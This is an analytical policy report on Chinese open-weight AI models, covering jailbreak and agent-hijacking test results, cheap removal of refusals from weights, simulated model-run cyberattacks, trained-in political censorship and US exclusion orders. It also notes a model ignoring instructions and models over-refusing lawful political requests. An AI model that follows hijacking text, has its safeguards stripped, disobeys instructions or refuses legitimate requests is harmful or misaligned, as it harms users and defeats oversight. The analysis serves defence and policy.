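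Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended heavily on how the tester described the task. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. The best of 30 public jailbreaks made little difference, and often made the model's answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building *exploits*, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.

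GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

GLM-5.2 was probably trained to look for signs of bad intentions, which a criminal can leave out of a request. A stricter model would refuse more criminals, but it would also refuse security staff, who build exploits to find out whether a flaw in their own systems is serious. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 illustrates how this can hinder legitimate users.

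### Chinese weights or open weights?

In the refusal and hijacking tests of July 2026, all the American models were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight. The American models also ran with their developers' additional safeguards, including separate programs that block dangerous requests, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI chose these conditions to match what an ordinary customer of the American services or someone running the Chinese weights would get. They are reasonable conditions for assessing what an attacker can use today, but not for measuring how much of the difference comes from Chinese training, because some of it comes from filters that an American company could also put around GLM-5.2.

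A fairer comparison would include Western open-weight models, as an older test did. According to SecurityWeek, Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking program on several models in early 2025, using 50 harmful prompts. The program succeeded with all 50 prompts on DeepSeek's model and with 26% on OpenAI's closed o1 model. Its success rate on the other models ranged from 36% to 96%. The 96% was on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, where it succeeded with only two fewer prompts than on DeepSeek's model.

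Cisco's test is old enough that its results may not apply to current models, and open-weight models don't necessarily perform poorly. The American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. But NIST's summary gives only one jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss compared with the closed ones.

An attacker can also remove a downloaded model's refusals, whatever country the model comes from. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported doing this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost at "a few thousand dollars in compute" for Z.ai's newest model, which is far more capable than Llama 2. A criminal gang could easily afford either amount.

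CAISI did not test any model after removing its refusals, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse these models. The gap between 94% and 8% therefore matters less than it seems, because it measures how much a lazy or unskilled attacker could get from each model by prompting alone. If the weights are public, a more capable attacker can raise an American model's rate to nearly 100% as well.

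Hijacking is different because the organisation that runs the weights has no reason to remove their resistance to it. An attacker who emails the ministry's agent can't change the model the ministry installed, so any weakness left by the developer's training still matters. But this weakness isn't unique to Chinese models either. CAISI developed its hijacking tests using an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks. GLM-5.2's results also show that a Chinese developer can make a fairly resistant model, so testing a model is a better way to judge its resistance than looking at its nationality.

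### The South Korean bank breaches

Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, links the breaches to an open-source tool from China that used a DeepSeek model. The tool is officially for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

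The breaches show how weak refusals can harm people who never chose the model. A rule forbidding Korean banks to use DeepSeek would not have protected them, because the attacker was the one using it. South Korea's suspension of app downloads the year before did not address this risk either, because it concerned privacy.

It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek's model contributed. The attacker might have succeeded with another open-weight model, or with the same tool and more patience. If the tool called DeepSeek's own interface, the company could have noticed the attacks, closed the account and kept records for the police, but it could not have seen or stopped the attacker if he ran the weights on his own machine.

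### What a purchasing ban can do

A ministry that bans DeepSeek's weights from its own computers can't have a DeepSeek agent hijacked there. This holds even if the model would have run on an American cloud. But banning a company by name is a crude way to prevent hijacking. Staff can still use an older American model or a poorly built agent that may be just as easy to hijack, and the ban also excludes a later DeepSeek model even if it does well in tests.

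The ministry could instead set a maximum hijacking rate for every agent it buys and require suppliers to measure that rate using both public and new attacks. The ministry would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its tools changed, which takes money and skilled staff. A small agency would probably have to rely on results from a body like CAISI, whose reports on most Chinese models have not covered hijacking.

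The ministry can also limit the damage a hijacked agent could do. An agent that reads emails from strangers should not be able to send files outside the ministry without a person's approval. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running the model themselves must provide their own access controls, logging, monitoring and security tests. These measures make an agent slower and more expensive, which cancels some of the savings from a free model, but they help with any model, including one with an undiscovered backdoor.

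None of these measures affects criminals who download the weights, because they don't follow procurement rules and may be in countries where no one will prosecute them.

### Choices before release

A developer has the most control over misuse before it publishes a model's weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios reported at the time. It gave selected partners access first. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

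Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The weights include the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

The training was not very effective either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

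Other testers have confirmed that the model is good at hacking. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. The firm had not seen an openly available model do better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry anyone planning to use it as an agent.

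Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected during the later rounds of training, and that the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploit benchmarks. A developer that discovers such an ability two weeks before launch has little time to address it.

A developer can also try to limit a model's ability to hack by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This would probably work only in part, because hacking also depends on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

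Removing knowledge from a model is harder to undo than training it to refuse. Someone who strips out refusals recovers abilities the model already had, but has to teach it anything it never learned. That takes suitable material and more computing power, though a government could easily afford both. Removing knowledge also leaves defenders with a model that knows less about attacks.

The most restrictive choice is to keep the weights private. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that protect important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before criminals had anything similar. But other defenders had to wait, and when weights are private, customers cannot run the model on an isolated machine or inspect its weights for backdoors.

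### Standards for developers

A common standard could require developers to test how much harm a model can do before they publish its weights. For open-weight models, the tests should include a version with the refusals removed, since attackers can make one cheaply. A dangerous model would then not look safe just because it has a high refusal rate. If the tests showed that a model was dangerous, the developer could delay its release, remove more training material or keep the model private.

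Such testing takes time and money, and the hardest part is getting every developer to do it. Z.ai is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, but still publishes weights that Americans can download. If the United States imposed strict tests only on its own developers, users who wanted a capable open-weight model might turn to Chinese ones. If Chinese developers adopted similar tests, as Z.ai's delay suggests some might, American companies would risk losing fewer users.

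### Stronger defences

No standard can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so possible victims also need better defences, and they don't have long to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If a closed model finds a new kind of flaw today, a bank may have only a few months to fix it before anyone can download a model that finds it too.

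The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting a simulated cyberattack, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The target was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

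No security staff monitored the simulated network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. A real company can therefore make such an attack much harder by fixing known flaws quickly, monitoring its network and responding to alarms. These ordinary precautions require spending every year, and the cost falls on the banks and hospitals that might be attacked, not on the developers who publish the weights.

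Open-weight models can reduce that bill. A hospital's technicians could use GLM-5.2 to search their own software for flaws without sending any of it to an outside company. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security evaluations found the model about as good as leading American ones at finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks, and that it cost roughly half as much to run. A ban on Chinese weights in public hospitals would deny technicians this help, but attackers could still use the model. An exception for defensive work on an isolated machine would preserve much of the benefit for hospitals.

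## Political censorship and bias trained into the weights

Chinese models often refuse political questions they should answer, or present the Chinese government's position as fact. A model that will help with a cyberattack may still refuse to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. An operator can produce the same result with a filter, so anyone who wants to prevent it needs to know whether it comes from the filter or the weights.

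### Telling a filter from trained behaviour

Some censorship clearly comes from the operator. When DeepSeek's app shows an answer and then deletes it, the model evidently wrote that answer. In early 2025, researchers sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's programming interface and sometimes got only the error message "Content Exists Risk", according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). That message almost certainly came from software around the model.

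In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1's published weights and found that the censorship persists without DeepSeek's servers. On sensitive subjects, R1 usually skipped its written reasoning and gave a stock reply. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that reunification was sure to come.

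A tester can separate the two causes by comparing the app's answers with those of a self-hosted copy. If the app blocks questions that the copy answers properly, the operator is censoring. If the copy also refuses or gives a slanted answer, the weights are enough to explain it, though the operator may be filtering as well. The comparison works only if both run the same version of the model and the copy has no filter or hidden instructions of its own.

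Naseh and colleagues took 10,030 questions that R1's weights had censored and gave them to a local copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13. The version on Alibaba's website refused much more often. A company that ran QwQ-32B on its own servers would therefore have avoided most of the refusals, but running R1 the same way would not have removed its refusals.

### What R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They took questions on these subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, since almost every model refuses those, and kept the ones that R1 censored.

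R1 answered 97.3% of the 10,030 questions with stock praise or official positions and refused the other 2.7%. The researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored, so this set doesn't show how often it censors. To measure that, they asked it 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored subject.

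When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The training may have had less effect in languages that DeepSeek focused on less. But these figures aren't evidence that R1 censors most in English, because the researchers chose questions that it had censored in English.

Language matters even more for the distilled versions of R1. In English, none of the six censored more than 0.3% of the questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined 32 answers that the 7-billion-weight version gave to sensitive questions in Chinese. Human reviewers found propaganda in 78% of them and judged none accurate. The two studies used different questions and definitions, but a ministry that tested this model only in English could easily have concluded that it was free of censorship and propaganda.

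### Chinese models compared with American ones

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) compares four Chinese models with five American ones. The researchers asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. In Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10% of the time, Ernie Bot 32%, DeepSeek about 36% and BaiChuan 60%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

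About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Weaker technology might explain some of these failures, but the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the subject matter was the main cause. Pan and Xu used the models' APIs, so their results don't show how much of the censorship was in the weights. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023.

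Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models: Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. The researchers asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% about a foreign country and 28.5% about an invented place. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do so for Chinese cities.

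General caution can't explain this gap, because the same models received the same requests. They also refused more often when a request involved organising people (59.7%) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism up but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the weights or from the operators' filters.

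When they repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and foreign countries shrank considerably, but evasive answers rose from 2% to 23%. Counting only refusals would have made the models look more open in Chinese than they were.

Frank found a similar problem when he put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to successive versions of Qwen, run from downloaded weights. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused to answer four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for pro-government slant. All the models scored close to neutral on comparable events in Western history, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University.

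The maximum score is probably too harsh. In another part of the study, the AI judge labelled 43 answers evasive, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of them. Sixteen questions is also a small sample. When Frank screened models with eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than Western ones. With 32 questions, the difference fell to nine points.

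Chinese models also differ from one another. In Frank's test of answers in Chinese, Z.ai's older GLM-4-9B was accurate 88% of the time and produced no propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts on request. Most Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to make well-founded criticisms of China than to make comparable harmless claims, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was an exception.

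### The rules Chinese developers follow

China's rules give its developers a strong reason to censor. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS. Pan and Xu report that the regulator has also audited how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

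A developer can comply by removing forbidden material from the training text, training the model on approved answers, or filtering what the finished model writes. Training on approved answers takes little work. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests changed little. It also censored answers on other political subjects.

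Judging by QwQ-32B, developers don't have to train most of the censorship into the weights, since a filter on the public service can do much of it. Developers that do train it into the weights probably publish the same weights abroad because maintaining a second version would cost more.

The rules also encourage developers to censor too much, because the regulator may punish a forbidden answer but has little reason to punish an unnecessary refusal. The models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without mobilising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models to classify such requests, the models correctly identified about 95% as not mobilising anyone. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

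None of these studies proves that the rules caused the censorship. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study from before the rules took effect, refused least often. That is consistent with the rules being the cause, but ChatGLM also grew out of academic research, and its makers may have had different priorities.

### American models lean too

American developers train on text from the Chinese internet, so their models can pick up some of its slant. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in AI training data and evidence that it influences answers. The article also reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers used Chinese instead of English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of such bias in every model it evaluated.

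American models can also be overcautious about authoritarian governments. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that models from four American developers were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech, according to Fortune. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none of those about a foreign country.

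Buyers of American models may therefore still encounter Chinese censorship, though probably much less of it, since 22.9% is far below 86.1%. But these studies mostly cover subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, and a French or Indian buyer may also want to know how a model handles subjects that are sensitive in Washington. Frank's Western questions, which included the internment of Japanese Americans, revealed no comparable censorship in the leading American models, but they don't cover everything on which an American company's assumptions might differ from a foreign customer's.

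### Attempts to repair the weights

Since anyone can retrain open weights, a company can try to remove the censorship. The American search company Perplexity tried this with R1 and named the result R1 1776. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company fine-tuned the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it used human reviewers and AI judges to look for evasive answers to more than 1,000 test questions, and reports that the model reasons as well as the original.

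R1 1776 censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, but it got some facts wrong, such as describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The researchers had two OpenAI models compare its answers to 600 questions with those the original R1 gave after they bypassed its censorship. One judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. These figures are not error rates, and the researchers had an interest in the result because they were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. Still, the figures suggest that retraining a model to answer censored questions can make it less accurate.

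In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The full-precision version resisted censorship, but a compressed copy again refused to discuss some subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Engineers compress a model by rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. The rounding may have undone some of the small changes from Perplexity's training. A company planning to run a compressed copy should therefore test that copy, even if the developer has tested the original.

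Later researchers tried changing a model's internal calculations while it runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that this cut refusals on China-related questions from 92% to 24% in a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, while keeping its safety refusals and most of its abilities. The results were weaker on smaller models. Fewer refusals don't show that the new answers are neutral.

Frank tried to remove the internal signal that marks a subject as politically sensitive. In Qwen3-8B, this also damaged the model's knowledge, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank considers the method successful in three other models, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Tests of a repaired model therefore need to measure whether its answers are accurate as well as how often it refuses.

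### Where bias does harm

A chatbot for the public carries the greatest risk, because people can ask it about anything and many won't know enough to recognise a false answer. A school that used R1 for history homework could teach the Chinese government's account of Taiwan. Business users can run into the same problem. eWeek reports that when researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no prediction and repeated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation.

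The risk is lower for a news summariser, because it works from a text that the user can check. Naseh and colleagues found no sign of censorship when R1 summarised or translated sensitive material, including the deleted Chinese articles. This is reassuring for the civil servant with her memo. But a summary can omit an important sentence and still look normal. A news agency could test for this by giving the model pairs of articles that differ only in the country they describe and checking whether the summaries omit different things.

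Political bias hardly matters for a warehouse tool that finds the shortest route between shelves. Its operator should still test it with the real names of customers and places, since CrowdStrike found that irrelevant political words could make R1's code less secure. Applying the same ban on biased models to this tool as to a public chatbot would add cost and prevent very little harm.

### Taiwan's tests

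Taiwan's National Security Bureau tested five Chinese services in 2025: DeepSeek, Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that the inspection covered both the security of the apps and the content they generated. The bureau found propaganda, historical bias and disinformation in the services' answers, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

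Tongyi failed 11 of the 15 security indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight, according to Particle.news' *Taiwan's NSB Flags Security Breaches, Pro-China Bias in Five China-Made AI Models*. Common faults included requesting the user's location and collecting screenshots. The security scores don't predict bias, since DeepSeek had the fewest failures even though heavy censorship is trained into the weights of its R1 model.

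Testing both parts together makes sense for someone deciding whether to install one of these apps. But an agency that wants to host the weights itself can ignore the security scores, and it can't tell from the apps' answers how much of the bias would remain. The bureau could find out by running its questions on the weights that can be downloaded. It could also test some American and European models to show how unusual the Chinese answers are.

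After the tests, a deputy minister told legislators that government agencies were prohibited from using AI applications developed in China, the Taipei Times reported. That prohibition, like Taiwan's earlier ban on DeepSeek's service, may not cover model weights hosted on a Taiwanese server.

### American rules on unbiased AI

One US government purchasing rule addresses bias directly and applies to models from any country. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must put these principles in new contracts, and a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirements in a May letter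 on its own purchasing.

Agencies must ask every supplier for a usage policy, documents describing the model or system, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Depending on how they will use the model, they may also ask about training outside the United States, changes made to comply with another government's rules, filters, hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. The answers to these optional questions could reveal censorship both in the weights and by the operator. The question about foreign rules is especially useful for Chinese models, because an honest answer would have to mention the requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

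However, the rule relies heavily on what suppliers disclose. A reseller may not know how a Chinese developer trained its model, and the developer may not want to say. The memo doesn't require agencies to test models themselves. An agency that buys a public chatbot could test it by asking matched questions like those of Liu and colleagues in every language its users speak, and having people check the answers for slant as well as refusals.

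Agencies also don't have to apply the rule's requirements to free open-source models, although the memo tells them to set up procedures for checking these models before use. An agency that downloads free weights could face weaker requirements than one that buys a product containing the same weights. National security systems are exempt too, though the budget office encourages their operators to follow the principles where feasible.

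The memo lets agencies match their questions to how a model will be used. It suggests that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that public-facing models may need extra documentation. An agency can therefore examine a chatbot closely without asking the supplier of a warehouse system how its model answers questions about Taiwan. The rule expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

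## United States rules that exclude a developer's technology

The US rule on unbiased AI applies to every supplier, and a Chinese developer could in principle satisfy it. Other US rules depend on who made the model. If officials exclude a developer under one of them, agencies have to stop using its technology even if it does well in tests, and in some cases even if it runs on an American computer.

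### The 2018 supply-chain law

In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The ban led to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act gave the government a standing procedure for dealing with suppliers it considers dangerous.

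The procedure begins when someone, inside or outside the government, refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body of officials from several agencies. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion or removal. As Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains, the council can't issue orders. Homeland Security decides whether to issue them for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, so one order covers only part of the government.

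The law can also affect American companies. The federal appeals court in Washington backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, and according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the judges read the 2018 Act broadly. The dispute did not involve Chinese law or foreign servers, but the ruling suggests that DeepSeek would have trouble overturning an order in court just by arguing that a narrower one would have been enough.

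### The order against Acronis

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under the Act against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The director's office didn't publish it until September, so contractors could not have learned of it from the public list for about two months.

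The order excludes Acronis and all its subsidiaries and affiliates from purchases by the intelligence agencies. It also requires Acronis products to be removed from those agencies' systems and from systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, a closely guarded class of intelligence. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that the entry on SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, gives the reasons only by reference to information that officials had relayed to Acronis in a notice. Contractors have to comply whether or not they know those reasons.

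Excluding a supplier by name works fairly well for a company like Acronis, which sells its software. An agency that bought the software would have contracts and invoices, so it can search its accounts for the company's name. A programmer at the agency who downloads R1's weights pays nothing and may rename the file, so the accounts won't show that the agency has the model.

### What contractors have to do

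Exclusion orders apply to private companies mainly through a clause in their federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The clause bars contractors from supplying excluded products to the government or using them in performing the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Contractors must check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that discovers an excluded product must report it within three business days and explain what it is doing about the product within another ten.

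The contractor also has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses anything on the list. The clause requires it to check information it already has, but not to conduct an audit. A firm that resells another company's document tool can therefore meet its duty without finding out that the tool runs on DeepSeek's weights.

It is also unclear what counts as "use". After the Acronis order, National Law Review warned that contractors were left to speculate. If an engineer asks DeepSeek's app to improve the wording of an email about a federal bridge project, a strict official might call that use in performing the contract, while the engineer's employer would probably say it had nothing to do with building the bridge.

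LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal that would move these duties to a new clause, apply one standard of inquiry to all supply-chain bans and set a 72-hour deadline for reports. The Department of Homeland Security is already replacing clause 52.204-30 in its own contracts, according to its *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*.

### The order against DeepSeek

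Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 is dated July 24, 2026. The department published it in the Federal Register on October 20. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length.

Most of the reasons in the order concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' systems. Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it fingerprint the user's device. Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data to China. The order also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one reason concerns the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

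The order's remedy is much broader than those reasons. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates, including through lists of approved products and online government marketplaces. They must also remove any DeepSeek products they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't define that phrase, which plainly covers more than products that send data to DeepSeek.

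The table compares each reason with the ways an agency might use the model.

| | DeepSeek's app or interface | Weights on an American cloud | Weights on an agency's isolated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Servers in China, under Chinese law** | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| **Accounts that collect personal data** | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| **Prompts that may reach China** | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
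| **Flaws in the iPhone app** | Applies to the app | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| **Malware or other vulnerabilities in the models** | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| **What the order requires** | Removal | Probably removal | Probably removal |

The public evidence for the first three reasons is good. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms where it stores data and what it collects, and the Chinese statutes are public. The evidence about the iPhone app is real but old. Bot Mutiny lists NowSecure's analysis among the sources for Mullin's order, but NowSecure published it in February 2025, about 17 months before the order. According to the Korean regulator, DeepSeek had fixed several of the app's weaknesses by April 2025.

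The sentence about malware has the least public evidence behind it, although the justification for removing the weights from an isolated machine depends on it. There is no publicly known case of malware in DeepSeek's own releases, and a weight-only file format removes most of the danger. The phrase "other security vulnerabilities" offers a better argument, because CAISI's 2025 tests had already shown how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek agents.

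The order's sources include the privacy policy and a House committee report. Bot Mutiny doesn't mention CAISI's tests among them, which is a little strange. Mullin also relied on the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which may include those tests or stronger evidence.

### Exceptions and interim advice

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception within 60 days after the order is issued. It needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and should describe any other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, approves or rejects the request in writing.

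The deadline is unclear. If the 60 days began on July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the public notice appeared. If they began with publication on October 20, agencies have until December 19. Agencies presumably received the order directly in July, but a contractor that learned of it in October might have had no time to help its customer prepare a request.

CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it may need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's weights. The case for one is very strong, because without this testing the government would know less about the models that criminals and foreign companies use.

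Until agencies remove the products, the order encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more detailed logs, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity. These measures could detect an employee's laptop contacting DeepSeek or a hijacked AI agent sending files to an unknown recipient, but not a flaw in code the model has written or a supplier's own connections to DeepSeek.

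The order doesn't apply to national security systems or to systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, mostly because the 2018 Act leaves defence and intelligence systems to other officials. Congress had also already dealt with DeepSeek in those systems.

Woollacott reports that the ban also covers contractors and subcontractors serving federal agencies. Companies without federal work can still use DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private computers and personal use are not affected.

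### What Congress has passed and proposed

In December 2025, Congress passed a law with separate provisions on DeepSeek for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The intelligence provision uses the TikTok-style wording about an "application", which may not cover downloaded weights. The defence provision is broader because it directs the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer.

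The legal status of the same copy of R1, on the same kind of isolated machine, could therefore vary between agencies. The Pentagon would have to remove it and a civilian agency probably would too, but an intelligence agency might be able to argue that the December law didn't forbid it. The intelligence agency would still have to follow its own security rules before installing a Chinese model.

Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a Senate bill that uses the same narrow wording. The budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing the app. If Congress had passed this bill instead of leaving the matter to Homeland Security, civilian agencies could probably have kept running DeepSeek models on American clouds.

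The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would exclude AI by country. The council created by the 2018 Act would list AI from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception, such as one for research. A company could get off the list by showing that a foreign adversary doesn't control it.

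The bill would fix a weakness in the DeepSeek order. The order lets a civilian agency replace R1 with a model from Alibaba or Z.ai, although the same Chinese laws apply to those companies and nobody can fully inspect their weights either. However, the bill would exclude a Chinese model even if it resisted hijacking as well as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests. Officials would also have to keep the list up to date as developers worldwide published derivatives of the models on it.

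### The clause on American AI systems

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 trying to decide how strictly to require that AI products be American. The first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It prohibited foreign AI systems outright in work on GSA contracts, including any components that "non-US entities" made, developed or controlled, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

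The draft would have treated French and Chinese models the same, and American hosting or testing would not have exempted a model. The draft would probably also have banned Perplexity's retrained R1 1776, because its original weights were developed in Hangzhou.

In June, GSA replaced the flat ban with a draft under which contractors would have had to "maximize" their use of models that met several criteria (Holland & Knight, 2026). An American company had to develop, manage and operate the model, and no foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of U.S. government data. The core model and the systems that stored data or produced output could not come from companies controlled by an adversary. The draft allowed some flexibility for incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components.

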